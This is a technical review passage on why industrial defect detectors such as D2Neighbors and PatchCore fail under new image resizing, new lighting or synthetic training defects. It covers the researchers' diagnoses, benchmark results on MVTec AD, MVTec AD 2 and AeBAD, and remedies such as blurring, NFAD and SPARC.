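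The antialiased images look cleaner, but D2Neighbors' F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80 on them. Its false negative rate rose from 4 to 26 per cent, so it passed about a quarter of defective items as good. PatchCore's F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.85. A factory could plausibly make this change, because antialiased resizing is the default in torchvision, a widely used image library.

Two variants of D2Neighbors support the diagnosis. One adds up the absolute differences between pixels instead of their squares, and the other adds up fourth powers. Suppose that speckle changes every pixel by 0.1 and a defect changes a few pixels by 1. One defect pixel then counts as much as 10 speckle pixels with absolute differences, 100 with squares and 10,000 with fourth powers. If speckle was the problem, F1 should fall most for the variant with absolute differences, and it did. That variant's F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.74,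 while the fourth-power variant's fell from 0.91 to 0.83.

### Why cleaner images hid the defects

The speckle had raised every score, and the threshold allowed for it. Suppose the speckle in each image adds 100 to a squared distance and a defect adds 60. Speckle in different images is unrelated, so the distance between two speckled images includes 100 from each. A good part then scores 200 and a defective part 260, and a threshold of 230 separates them. After the change, the new image has no speckle, so only the stored image's 100 remains. The good part scores 100 and the defective part 160, so the detector passes both.

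BIFOLD describes the result similarly, saying that with less noise in the data, the model can classify every item as normal and fail to raise an alarm.

As with a dimmer lamp that lowers every score equally, AUROC would not change, but the false negative rate would rise from zero to 100 per cent. A new threshold of 130 would fix this. Kauffmann and colleagues report F1 and false negative rates but not AUROC, so it is unclear how much of the real loss a new threshold would have recovered. They mention updating the classifier built on the scores, but object that somebody would have to do this again for each new task.

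The speckle in the example adds the same amount to the scores of good and defective parts, so it doesn't predict the label and isn't a shortcut. D2Neighbors also had no defective images to learn such a link from. Its threshold still made it depend on something irrelevant. "Clever Hans" fits this case more easily than "shortcut", at least where background detail lifted a defective item over the threshold.

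### A blur at the input

Kauffmann and colleagues repaired both detectors by blurring every image over an 11 × 11 pixel window before the detector received it. They added this step before building the detectors, so the stored good images were blurred too. The table gives F1 for the original resizing, the new resizing, and the new resizing plus the blur.

| Category | D2Neighbors, original | New resizing | New, with blur | PatchCore, original | New resizing | New, with blur |
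|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Capsule | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Pill | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Toothbrush | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Wood | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The blur worked because it targeted the difference found in the diagnosis. Images from the two resizing methods differ mainly in fine detail, so blurring makes them nearly the same while keeping the middle frequencies that show the defects. In the worked example, the good part would score about 0 and the defective part about 60 with either method.

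The repair also helps to rule out the possibility that antialiasing had erased the defects. Kauffmann and colleagues suspect something of this kind for PatchCore's toothbrushes, where the fault is often a few thin, bent hairs. But the blur removes even more fine detail than antialiasing does, and PatchCore reached 0.98 with it. The antialiased images must still have contained enough evidence of the defects, but a detector built on speckled images failed to use it.

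Augmentation is the more usual remedy, but it would probably not have worked here. Roth and colleagues did not use it for PatchCore because augmentation requires prior knowledge of the product. For D2Neighbors, it would mean storing a smooth copy of every good image alongside the speckled one. In the worked example with an ordinary minimum, a smooth defective part would then score 60 against the smooth copies, while a speckled good part would score 100. No single threshold could separate good parts from defective ones across both kinds of image, because the smooth copies would make smooth images count as normal without making the detector less sensitive to speckle.

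The blur can make fine defects harder to detect. With the original resizing, it lowered PatchCore's F1 on wood from 0.98 to 0.95, and it might erase a hairline scratch altogether. It also would not protect a detector against a new lamp, which changes broad areas of light and dark. Kauffmann and colleagues tested the blur only against the change that had exposed the problem.

### Five categories and a generous score

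The experiment covers one simulated change and five of the 15 categories. Kauffmann and colleagues chose those five because D2Neighbors scored well on them. That is a sensible way to look for good scores reached for bad reasons, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

The selection has a further weakness, because F1 is easy to inflate on MVTec's test images. The capsule test has 109 defective items and only 23 good ones, so a program that labelled every capsule defective would have 100 per cent recall, 83 per cent precision and an F1 of 0.90. On the pills, with 141 defective items and 26 good ones, it would score 0.92. D2Neighbors scored 0.91 on the capsules and 0.92 on the pills. The program would average 0.88 over the five categories, which is higher than either detector scored after the change in resizing.

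Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, had tested a detector much like D2Neighbors on the same products. Its AUROC was 56.2 per cent on capsules, barely better than guessing, and 69.1 per cent on pills. The set-up differed, so these figures do not apply exactly to D2Neighbors. Still, D2Neighbors may never have been very good at recognising defective capsules. The fall from 0.91 to 0.73 may only mean that its threshold no longer led it to flag nearly everything as defective.

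The evidence is most convincing for wood. The earlier detector could tell good boards from bad ones, with an AUROC of 94.7 per cent, and the F1 of D2Neighbors fell from 0.93 to 0.67. The evidence for PatchCore is thinner. About three quarters of its average loss comes from toothbrushes, for which the test set has just 42 images. Without that category, its F1 would have fallen by only about 0.02.

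### Was it the design or the data?

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the effect more to the design of the models than to the data. A classifier trained on labelled defects can learn which frequencies matter, because ignoring the others lowers its loss. An anomaly detector has no labelled defects to learn from, and nothing in its defect-free training images indicates that wood grain is irrelevant.

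The argument comes from the 2020 study, which examined three types of detector on MVTec. The first was a kernel density estimator, which takes a soft minimum of squared pixel distances, much as D2Neighbors does. The second was an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds an image; a poor reconstruction suggests a defect. The third measured distances between features from a network pretrained on other images.

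All three detectors gave some correct answers for odd reasons. On a bottle with a large contamination in the middle, the autoencoder's score came from fine details near the rim, which were normal but harder for it to reproduce than the contamination. On zippers, the third detector's score came mostly from the edge of the fabric, although the fault was an opening in the zip.

Kauffmann and colleagues derived the density estimator's fault from its formula. In images with very many pixels, the distances from a new image to all the stored ones tend to be similar, so the soft minimum behaves like an average. The average squared distance to a set of images equals the squared distance to their mean image plus a constant. The detector therefore measures how far a board is from the average board, in which the stripes of different boards have blurred together. Every real board has stripes that the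 average lacks, so the stripes raise its score, and they would still do so if another thousand photographs of good boards were added.

To measure the problem, they defined a Clever Hans score: a detector's AUROC minus the agreement between its heat map and the true outline of the defect. On toothbrushes, the third detector had an AUROC of 96.4 per cent and a Clever Hans score of 76.0, so the agreement was only 20.4. Averaging the three detectors' scores gave a lower AUROC than the third detector alone, but also a lower, and therefore better, Clever Hans score. They ranked the combination first on the two measures together.

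That ranking depends on a debatable measure of agreement, cosine similarity, which penalises a heat map for covering only part of a defect. A map that evenly covers one quarter of a stain, and nothing else, gets 50 per cent, although the detector is using only the stain. The score can therefore be high even for a detector that relies on the defect itself.

In the 2024 study, Kauffmann and colleagues classified fish using SimCLR and Barlow Twins, image networks that learn without class labels by matching different crops of the same picture. Both relied on the people holding the fish. The accuracy of Barlow Twins fell from 83.1 to 75.6 per cent on pictures that all contained people, rebalanced so that a person was no longer a clue to the species. The accuracy of a network trained with labels fell less, from 86.2 to 84.2 per cent.

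The claim about design seems right for D2Neighbors, since adding up squared differences over a whole image is bound to include irrelevant ones. But the failure also depended on speckled images and a threshold set on them. PatchCore has a very different design, and the same blur fixed it, which suggests that image preparation mattered too.

### What a heat map can show

Engineers often treat a heat map that falls on the background as a sign of a bad classifier. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, using computer-generated traffic signs. They made six datasets of 82 kinds of sign, three with each sign in its likely surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside, and three with random surroundings. They then measured how much of each heat map fell on the sign, using Kernel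 SHAP, which estimates how much each region of the image contributes to the classifier's answer.

For one modern network and signs seen from the front, the background received 37 per cent of the positive contributions after training with likely surroundings. It still received 34 per cent after training with random surroundings, which gave no clue to the sign. Shape is probably one reason, because a network needs pixels from both sides of an edge to recognise a triangle. When Sielemann and colleagues trained a network only on triangular signs, so that the outline no longer distinguished them, the background's share fell from 42 to 34 per cent.

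The link between sign and surroundings did little harm to accuracy. The network trained with likely surroundings was 99.89 per cent accurate on new images of that kind and 99.80 per cent accurate on images with random surroundings. Where the link held, networks trained with likely surroundings did consistently but very slightly better than the others. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that using the background is not bad in itself and that its value depends on where the network will be used. With accuracies this close to 100 per cent, though, the task left little room for a shortcut to reduce accuracy.

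Their results also show that heat maps depend on the method used to make them. Grad-CAM produced the opposite result for the same network, with less weight on the background after training with likely surroundings than after training with random ones.

A background pixel can even make a classifier more reliable. Suppose a sensor reading on the part is a + b, where a is the darkness caused by a defect and b is the effect of the lamp, and a reading on the background is b alone. The background reading contains no information about defects, but subtracting it from the reading on the part leaves a. Statisticians call a variable like b a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) names lighting as a possible suppressor in image classification.

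In simulations for *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), many explanation methods, including LRP, gave importance to suppressor variables. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) proves a similar result for several methods in a simple two-class problem, and concludes that nobody can interpret their output without knowing how the data are distributed. A heat map that highlights the background could therefore reflect a shortcut or a sensible correction for the lamp.

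D2Neighbors cannot make that correction, because squared differences only add to its score. Its heat maps are unusually trustworthy, since they divide up a simple sum instead of approximating a deep network. But they show every part of the score, including any part that is the same for every item and so has no effect on which items score highest. Only the change of resizing showed that the fine detail affected decisions. Kauffmann and colleagues published no such heat maps for PatchCore, so the evidence that it depended on fine detail comes from the resizing test and the blur.

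## Defect detectors tested under new lighting

A new lamp changes the light that reaches the camera, whereas new resizing software changes the image after it has been taken. Software can imitate a new lamp only roughly, even when it does more than brighten the picture. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025), for example, describes a test that multiplied the brightness, contrast and saturation of some inspection images by factors between 0.5 and 1.5, and added artificial shadows to others. Several groups have therefore photographed products under different lamps, so that a detector can learn from good parts in one light and be tested on good and defective parts in another.

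### From MVTec AD to MVTec AD 2

MVTec AD, the dataset used in the resizing experiment, no longer distinguishes well between the best detectors. Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026), in *NFAD*, list nine detectors with AUROCs between 97.7 and 99.7 per cent on it. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025), in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, report that the leading methods' scores for locating defects are often within one percentage point of each other, so chance differences between training runs can determine their ranking.

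Heckler-Kram and colleagues built the successor, MVTec AD 2, to be harder. It has more than 8,000 images of eight products: cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs and walnuts. Some are transparent or overlap, some vary a lot even without defects, and some have extremely small defects. The training images show defect-free items under regular lighting. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that the test images show each product under at least four lighting conditions, including too little light, too much light and additional lamps.

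MVTec, the software company that publishes the dataset, divides the test images into three sets. The public set covers every lighting condition and comes with outlines of the defects. The private set uses regular lighting, and the mixed private set shows the same scenes under varied lighting. MVTec withholds the outlines for both private sets and scores submissions on its own server.

The usual score on this dataset is AU-PRO, the area under the per-region overlap curve, which measures how well a detector locates defects. The detector gives every pixel an anomaly score. At a given threshold, the per-region overlap (PRO) is the share of a defect's pixels that score above the threshold, averaged over all defects. A lower threshold raises the overlap, but it also raises the false positive rate t, the share of defect-free pixels that the detector marks. AU-PRO averages the overlap over all false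 positive rates up to a limit τ:

AU-PRO = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ PRO(t) dt

Every defect counts equally, whatever its size. If a detector marks all of a 900-pixel stain and none of a 100-pixel scratch, it finds 90 per cent of the defective pixels, but its overlap is 50 per cent. Random scores give an overlap equal to t, the share of sound pixels marked as defective. Averaged from zero up to the limit, this overlap gives a score of 15 per cent at the older limit of 0.30 and 2.5 per cent at the stricter limit of 0.05. Heckler-Kram and colleagues prefer 0.05, because a detector that marks nearly a third of the sound surface is useless in a factory.

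### Large falls between benchmarks

An earlier dataset, AeBAD, contains images of aircraft engine blades. Its main part, AeBAD-S, has 521 training images of good blades and 1,639 test images. Some test images match the training conditions, and the others differ in background, illumination or viewpoint. *Robust AD* (2025) adds metal parts, circuit boards photographed at different times of day, and piles of packets on various backgrounds.

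Han, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, cite two large falls for PatchCore, the detector that compares patches of an image with stored patches from good parts. Its AUROC is 99.1 per cent on MVTec AD and 71.0 on AeBAD-S. Its AU-PRO is 92.7 per cent on MVTec AD and 53.8 on MVTec AD 2, with a limit of 0.30. (*SuperAD* gives 53.8 as the score at 0.05, but other published results put PatchCore at about 42 or lower there, so 0.30 is more likely right.)

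These falls can't be attributed to new lighting alone, because the products, the defects and the framing changed as well, as Han and colleagues point out. NFAD, the detector that Cao and colleagues propose, has an AUROC of 99.0 per cent on MVTec AD, 90.6 per cent on the AeBAD-S images that match the training conditions, and 91.7 per cent on those with new illumination. For this detector, the whole gap between the datasets appears without any change in lighting. Because NFAD corrects for lighting, its scores can't be used to estimate how much new lighting affects PatchCore, but they do suggest that the blades in AeBAD-S are harder to inspect than the products in MVTec AD.

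The 71.0 per cent is also only approximate, because reported scores for PatchCore on AeBAD-S differ by about seven points. Cao and colleagues report 68.5, and Han and colleagues got 64.1 in their own runs, which excluded a few of the good test images.

*Robust AD* reports a contrasting result for one product, on which five detectors did better under changed lighting. PatchCore's AUROC was 87.9 per cent in what appears to be the original setting and 96.6 per cent under the changed lighting. Either the new light made the defects easier to see, or the images in that group were easier to begin with.

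### The same scenes under different lamps

The two private sets of MVTec AD 2 allow a much cleaner comparison because they show the same scenes. In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) list their own results beside those published by Heckler-Kram and colleagues. The table gives AU-PRO in per cent at the limit of 0.05. EfficientAD-S trains a student network to imitate a fixed one on good images, and treats disagreement between them as a sign of a defect. INP-Former summarises the normal content of each image in a few "prototypes" and tries to rebuild the image's features from them, which should fail where there is a defect.

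| Detector | Pixels per side | Regular lighting | Mixed lighting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientAD-S | 256 | 30.8 | 19.2 | −11.6 |
| PatchCore | 256 | 28.8 | 26.0 | −2.8 |
| EfficientAD-S | 512 | 40.0 | 25.3 | −14.7 |
| PatchCore | 512 | 41.9 | 35.8 | −6.1 |
| INP-Former, one prototype | 392 | 37.14 | 33.98 | −3.16 |
| INP-Former, six prototypes | 392 | 34.51 | 28.46 | −6.05 |

PatchCore's score drops by three to six points under new lighting here, far less than the 39-point drop between the benchmarks, though the two figures use different limits. The mixed set also includes some regular lighting, so the loss under unseen lamps alone is probably larger. *SuperAD* reports a much larger drop of 51.1 per cent for MSFlow. This is presumably a relative loss, since the scores in the table are too low to fall by 51 points.

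At 256 pixels, EfficientAD-S beats PatchCore by two points under regular lighting but loses to it by nearly seven under mixed lighting. A developer who chose between them by their scores under the training lighting would have picked the one that does worse under new lighting. This is the same weakness of the held-out test, this time with the products unchanged.

Liang and Osorio Rivera then split INP-Former's results on the public set by lighting condition. The table gives the change from regular lighting in percentage points, comparing the same products each time.

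| Lighting | Products | One prototype, AUROC | One prototype, AU-PRO | Six prototypes, AUROC | Six prototypes, AU-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposed | 8 | +0.7 | −0.3 | +1.1 | +0.5 |
| Underexposed | 8 | −2.6 | −3.1 | −4.0 | −4.7 |
| Shift 1 | 8 | −5.1 | −4.3 | −1.7 | −9.3 |
| Shift 2 | 7 | −0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | −3.4 |
| Shift 3 | 7 | −6.7 | −1.4 | −2.5 | −5.9 |
| Shift 4 | 1 | +6.7 | −8.9 | +12.0 | −13.2 |

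Too little light worsened both scores for both versions, while too much light barely changed them. The other rows are harder to interpret because "shift 1" can mean a different lamp arrangement for the vials than for the rice.

The sample is also small. Liang and Osorio Rivera trained each version once, and each product has 15 defective and 4 to 12 good images per condition. If one good image moved from the lowest score to the highest, the product's AUROC would fall by 8 points with 12 good images and by 25 points with four. This would move the eight-product average by one to three points, and most of the AUROC changes in the table are no larger than that. Repeating the same scenes under every lamp helps somewhat, since a walnut that is hard to classify under one lamp is equally hard under the others.

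The version with six prototypes had an AUROC of 99.7 per cent on MVTec AD. On MVTec AD 2, it had 68.2 per cent under regular lighting alone and 63.4 per cent on all the public images together. So the drop between the benchmarks was already 31.5 points under regular lighting, compared with 36.3 points on all the public images.

Measuring AUROC separately in each condition can miss a shift in scores, though, because the AUROC within dim light doesn't change if dim light raises every score equally. Pooling the conditions can reveal the shift because it also compares good fabric in one light with defective fabric in another. With six prototypes, INP-Former's AUROC on fabric was between 69.7 and 74.6 per cent in each of the six conditions, but 69.2 per cent when they were pooled. The difference is small, but consistent with a shift in scores between conditions.

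None of these averages shows that a detector relied on something irrelevant, because a new lamp can also hide a dent. A better test would count how many good items the detector passes under regular lighting but flags when only the lamp changes. The public set has the labels and repeated scenes needed for that test.

### When the benchmark becomes the target

Developers may be tempted to tune anomaly detectors on the test images. With an ordinary classifier, they can set aside some labelled defects for choosing settings, but an anomaly benchmark usually has labelled defects only in its test set. The training and validation images are all defect-free, so developers cannot use them to test whether a setting catches more defects. MVTec publishes the test labels for the original MVTec AD, so a developer can check the test score after every pass through the training images, stop when it peaks and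 report the result from the best pass.

This is regressional Goodhart, and its size depends on how much the scores vary by chance. Liang and Osorio Rivera trained a version of INP-Former without its prototypes five times on MVTec AD, and its AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.65 points. If ten checkpoints of a detector varied independently by that much, the best would score about one point above the average. When nine detectors lie within two points, that gain would move a detector up several places in the ranking. The complete INP-Former had a standard deviation of only 0.01. In a separate run, its scores were still rising slowly at the last recorded pass, so picking the best pass would have gained nothing.

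Thresholds can be misused in the same way. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original *SuperAD* program set each product's threshold to the value that gave the highest F1 on labelled test images. A factory that has just changed its lamps has no labelled defects under the new lighting, so it could not set its thresholds that way.

Centre cropping is a less obvious problem. INP-Former's standard recipe for MVTec AD shrinks an image to 448 pixels a side and keeps the middle 392, which discards 23 per cent of the area. This doesn't lower the score if the defects are in the middle, or if the scoring program also crops the defect outlines, because a chip at the edge is then removed from both the image and the outlines. In a factory, the detector would miss that chip. MVTec AD 2 includes defects at the borders, and Liang and Osorio Rivera scored whole images on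 it.

Settings chosen on an old benchmark can also fail on a new one without misuse of test labels. INP-Former uses six prototypes by default, and on MVTec AD this gave an AU-PRO of 94.95 per cent, compared with 92.21 per cent for one prototype. On MVTec AD 2, one prototype did better than six on the public set and both private sets, and its lead was largest under mixed lighting.

The private labels and a limit on submissions make tuning much harder. Liang and Osorio Rivera could submit only two of their seven prototype settings to the server. In 2025 the organisers of the Visual Anomaly and Novelty Detection (VAND) challenges used MVTec AD 2 for their Adapt & Detect track, as MVTec's *Advancing Anomaly Detection* (2025) announced, and many successful entrants tuned their method separately for each product. The 2026 challenge, VAND 4.0, restricts tuning further by requiring one architecture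 and one group of settings for all eight products. It ranks entries on each private set and averages the two ranks.

### Remedies that need no images from the new light

The easiest remedy is to vary the brightness of the training images. Roming and colleagues did this in SuperADD, their entry for VAND 4.0. Like PatchCore, SuperADD keeps a memory bank of defect-free patches. Before filling the bank, it multiplies the pixel values of each training image by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2.

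As they describe it, the program subtracts an average grey from every pixel before multiplying, so the factor changes contrast rather than exposure. If the average grey is 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, a factor of 1.2 darkens a pixel of 0.20 to 0.15, whereas a longer exposure would brighten it to 0.24. The contrast change may still help, but it doesn't quite reproduce a longer exposure.

The table gives the average F1 over all pixels for SuperADD and the leading 2025 entries, in per cent.

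| Entry | Regular lighting | Mixed lighting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperADD (2026) | 57.42 | 54.35 | −3.07 |
| ISVL (2025) | 53.81 | 51.43 | −2.38 |
| RoBiS (2025) | 51.00 | 46.52 | −4.48 |
| SuperAD (2025) | 47.8 | 43.2 | −4.6 |
| ASEG (2025) | 47.5 | 44.49 | −3.01 |

SuperADD, which builds on SuperAD, scores 9.6 points higher than SuperAD under regular lighting and 11.2 points higher under mixed lighting. Only the difference between these two gains, about a point and a half, reflects better handling of new lighting. Even that may not come from the augmentation, since SuperADD also uses a newer network, overlapping image tiles, a different choice of stored patches and a different threshold. ISVL's score dropped less under mixed lighting than SuperADD's did.

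Some nearly complete failures don't show up in the averages. On cans, SuperADD's F1 fell from 11.59 to 0.38 per cent and SuperAD's from 17.3 to 1.9. Shiny metal alone can't explain these drops, because SuperADD's F1 on sheet metal hardly changed, from 55.74 to 55.47.

SuperADD also did much worse on the private wall plug images than on the public ones, with an F1 of 26.43 against 79.16. Roming and colleagues attribute this to subtler defects in the private images. They also used the public set to assess their method while developing it, which could explain a little of the gap.

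Detectors trained to ignore imaging conditions do not always outperform detectors without that training. FiCo builds on an earlier method that learns from altered copies of good images. In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, it reached an AUROC of 75.7 per cent on AeBAD-S. RD4AD, an older detector from the same family with no special provision for new conditions, reached 81.1.

NFAD uses altered copies differently. A fixed teacher network describes each patch of an image by 768 numbers at each of four layers, and a student network learns to reproduce those numbers on good images. The difference r between them is large where something looks unusual. Cao and colleagues then change the brightness, contrast, colour or shading of good training images, or replace the background, and record how each change moves the teacher's numbers. They keep the 16 directions in which the lighting changes move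 the numbers most, and 16 more for the backgrounds. With those 32 directions as the columns of a matrix V, the detector deletes their part of every difference:

r′ = r − VVᵀr

For example, if r is (3, 4) and the lamp affects only the first number, r′ is (0, 4). The detector no longer reacts to the lamp, but it also misses any defect that changes only the first number.

This second effect appeared on AeBAD-S, where 42.0 per cent of the squared length of r lay in the deleted directions for defective patches and 42.1 per cent for good ones, compared with 4.2 per cent for 32 random directions. Lighting and defects therefore move the features in much the same directions, and the deletion removes much of the evidence for a defect. Cao and colleagues argue that the deletion still works because it shrinks r about equally for good and defective patches, which preserves the contrast between them. To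 mark individual pixels, the detector keeps the directions that act most locally.

Deleting the directions raised the AUROC from 86.7 to 91.0 per cent on AeBAD-S and from 98.3 to 99.0 on MVTec AD. The best earlier method scored 84.6 on AeBAD-S, so about a third of NFAD's lead over it comes from the underlying detector. NFAD scored lowest on changes in viewpoint, at 86.0 per cent, which makes sense because none of the alterations moves the camera.

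It is less clear how much the method helps under real lamps. For good patches, the deletion removed 44 per cent of the squared difference under new illumination and 40 per cent when nothing had changed. The new illumination on AeBAD-S may have been mild, or brightening an image in software may capture only part of what a lamp does. On VisA, a set of 12 products, the gain reached 5.9 points, but there too the researchers had altered the contrast in software.

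### Remedies that need a few new images

Other methods use photographs of good parts taken after the lighting has changed. The simplest align the features of the new images with those of the old ones. CORAL matches how the features vary together across images. Batch-normalisation adaptation replaces the averages and spreads stored in the network with values from the new images, or with a mixture of new and old values.

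Han and colleagues compared these with their own method, SPARC, and gave each the same eight good images. The table shows the average change in percentage points for three detectors, including PatchCore. The last column covers only MVTec AD 2, and the others also cover AeBAD-S.

| Correction | AUROC | AU-PRO, limit 0.30 | AU-PRO, limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | +1.8 | −2.8 | −2.5 |
| Batch normalisation, new values | −0.5 | +2.1 | +4.4 |
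| Batch normalisation, mixed values | +1.5 | +4.0 | +6.1 |
| SPARC | +12.9 | +3.4 | +2.7 |

SPARC is much better at telling defective images from good ones, but batch normalisation with mixed values is better at locating the defects. CORAL gained only 3.0 points of AUROC when Han and colleagues gave it every good test image, so a shortage of images doesn't explain its poor results.

SPARC works on each position in the image separately. It takes the features of the eight good images at that position, computes their mean μ, and finds the directions in which the eight differ from one another. There are at most seven of these, since eight differences from a mean always sum to zero. The correction removes a new feature's deviation from the mean along those directions:

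f′ = f − VVᵀ(f − μ)

If two calibration images have features (2, 5) and (4, 5), their mean is (3, 5) and they differ only in the first number. SPARC then changes a new feature of (7, 9) to (3, 9), replacing the first number with the calibration mean. For detectors such as PatchCore, it applies the same correction to the stored training features.

Han and colleagues report that SPARC raised PatchCore's AUROC on MVTec AD 2 from 68.7 to 83.6 per cent. That is the largest improvement for PatchCore in any of these studies, but there are two reasons to expect a smaller gain in a factory.

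SPARC does not remove what the eight images have in common. When they come from a mixture of lamps, as random draws from the test images of MVTec AD 2 usually do, the differences between them show how lamps change the features. A factory that installs one new lamp would get eight images under that lamp, and they would differ mainly in other ways. AeBAD-S is closer to this situation, because Han and colleagues calibrated each of its four conditions separately. PatchCore gained only 2.2 points on that dataset. Of the six detectors that compare new images with stored good ones, five gained between 0.6 and 5.2 points and one gained 14.5.

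The other reason is the repeated scenes. The public test images of cans include 12 good images in each of six lighting conditions. If the same 12 scenes appear in each condition, eight random draws would cover about half of them. SPARC would then have had images of many of the good test cans under other lighting, but none of the defective ones. That would make the good cans look more normal and raise the AUROC without making defect localization much better, and PatchCore's AU-PRO on MVTec AD 2 did rise by only 2.9 points.

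Han and colleagues checked for this by removing every image of any scene they had used for calibration. The AUROC gains shrank but remained positive for most detectors, and the results for locating defects were mixed. These results are the better guide for a factory, where the parts on the line are never the ones in the calibration images.

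## Classifiers trained on synthetic defects

Anomaly detectors get around the shortage of defective parts by learning from good ones. Alternatively, a program can create synthetic defects by altering photographs of good parts and labeling the results defective. A model then trains on the original and altered photographs. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Industrial Anomaly Synthesis*, note that some real flaws appear only under a microscope or in X-rays, and that experts have to mark them.

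Synthesis also gives both classes the same camera, lamp and background, because they come from the same photographs, an advantage the survey doesn't mention. In the imaginary factory with the bright repair bench, the developer could draw cracks onto photographs of castings on the conveyor. Brightness would then no longer predict the label, although the drawing itself might.

### From noise to a defect

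Many programs follow the recipe of Zavrtanik, Kristan and Skočaj (2021), in *DRÆM*:

1. Generate Perlin noise, a random pattern that varies smoothly from place to place, like cloud cover.
2. Pick a random threshold. The pixels above it form a mask M of irregular blobs.
3. Take a picture A from an unrelated collection of textures and alter its colour, sharpness or contrast at random.
4. Blend A into the good image I inside the mask, with a random opacity β between 0.1 and 1.

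The new image is

I′ = (1 − M)I + M[(1 − β)I + βA]

where M is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. If a pixel of the part has a brightness of 0.60 and the texture has 0.20, an opacity of 0.5 gives 0.40, which is easy to see. An opacity of 0.1 gives 0.56, which is not. The mask also gives the exact outline of each defect at no cost.

Other programs copy a piece of one good image into another, or use generative models, which draw more convincing defects but need more computing. Kang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection by Effectively Leveraging Synthetic Images*, train first on many defects made with the DRÆM recipe, which needs little computing, and then on 300 images from a general image editor that follows text prompts such as "scratch". The editor sometimes distorts the whole object, so a second program counts the points that match between the original and edited images. Too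 few matches mean the object has changed, and too many mean the editor added no defect.

### Marks of the synthesis

In a training set made with the DRÆM recipe, every defective image contains a patch of foreign texture with a seam around it, and no good image does. A classifier can therefore separate the two classes perfectly by detecting the seam alone, and this would also work on a held-out test set of synthetic defects made the same way. A real scratch has no seam, so a classifier that relied on seams would pass a scratched part as good.

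Tao and Choi (2026), in *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real*, warn that synthetic corruptions may create shortcuts with no counterpart in real defects. Wang and colleagues list blending artefacts and inconsistent boundaries among the weaknesses of pasted textures. Both papers are reviews, and neither supports its point with a measurement of what a classifier relied on.

To test for this, a program could use the same masks to blend a matching patch from one good part into another. If the classifier labels the result defective, it is responding to the seam. Adding such images to the training set, labelled as good, would weaken the shortcut for the same reason that randomising a planted mark does.

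Zavrtanik and colleagues provide indirect evidence that a network trained on synthetic defects can overfit to their appearance. They trained a network to mark synthetic defects and tested it on the real ones in MVTec AD, where its AUROC was 0.939. Their full system, which adds a second network, reached 0.980 with the same synthetic defects. They attribute the difference to overfitting by the single network. That is plausible, but the full system also has more information to work with, which could account for some of the difference. The single network's AUROC was also still fairly high, given that it had never seen a real defect.

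### Reusable load carriers

*Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers* (Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result outside the benchmark. Small load carriers are boxes that factories reuse to move parts. The study has 3,085 photographs of four types of carrier from a working environment, 1,929 good and 1,156 defective. Even good carriers are worn and discoloured, so a classifier has to tell damage from ordinary use.

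The researchers deliberately kept the classifier simple. They used a network pretrained on other images, without changing it, to turn each photograph into a list of numerical features. For each type of carrier, they then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability of "defective". The good images in training were real. The table shows the AUROC on real defects.

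| Defects used in training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ten types of noise, basic recipe | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| DRÆM's recipe with Perlin noise | 0.65 |
| The researchers' own recipe | 0.70 |
| With 5 per cent of the real training defects | 0.81 |
| With 10 per cent of the real training defects | 0.88 |

The ten types of synthetic defect included Perlin noise, checkerboards and salt-and-pepper noise. In the basic recipe, the mask covered 5 to 25 per cent of the image, could fall anywhere, and contained no outside texture. The classifier trained on the worst of the ten types did slightly worse than guessing.

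The researchers' own recipe starts from fractal Brownian motion, which sums noise at finer and finer scales. It places the mask mainly on the carrier instead of the background, limits it to 1 to 3 per cent of the image to match the size of real defects, and fills it with an outside texture. Because the recipe changed the noise, size, position and filling together, the improvement to 0.70 can't be attributed to any one of them.

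A few real defects helped far more. Five per cent of all 1,156 defective images would be 58, or about 14 for each type of carrier, but the actual number was smaller because some of those images were in the test set. Wahyudi and colleagues describe these runs in one place as adding real defects to the synthetic ones and in another as training on the real ones. They give only one score for each share of real defects, so it is unclear whether the synthetic defects contributed anything to the score of 0.88.

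On the five texture categories of MVTec AD, such as carpet and leather, the same method reached an AUROC of 0.995 with synthetic defects alone and 0.994 with 10 per cent of the real defects. On the ten object categories, the corresponding scores were 0.87 and 0.89. A developer who had tested synthetic defects only on MVTec AD would have had little reason to expect 0.70 on the carriers.

### The angle between synthetic and real defects

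To see why, Wahyudi and colleagues compared how the two kinds of defect change an image's features. The average features of real defective images minus those of good images give the real shift, d_real. The average change from a good image to its synthetic version gives d_syn. The angle between the two is

θ = arccos[(d_syn · d_real) / (‖d_syn‖ ‖d_real‖)]

The angle between the feature changes caused by synthetic and real defects is 0° when the changes have the same direction and 90° when they are unrelated. If real defects raise only the first of two features and synthetic ones raise both equally, the angle is 45°.

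Even two random halves of the real defects differ a little, so the angle between them is a reasonable lower limit for the value. The study reports this angle as 23° for the carriers. For the other two groups, it can be calculated from the published gaps.

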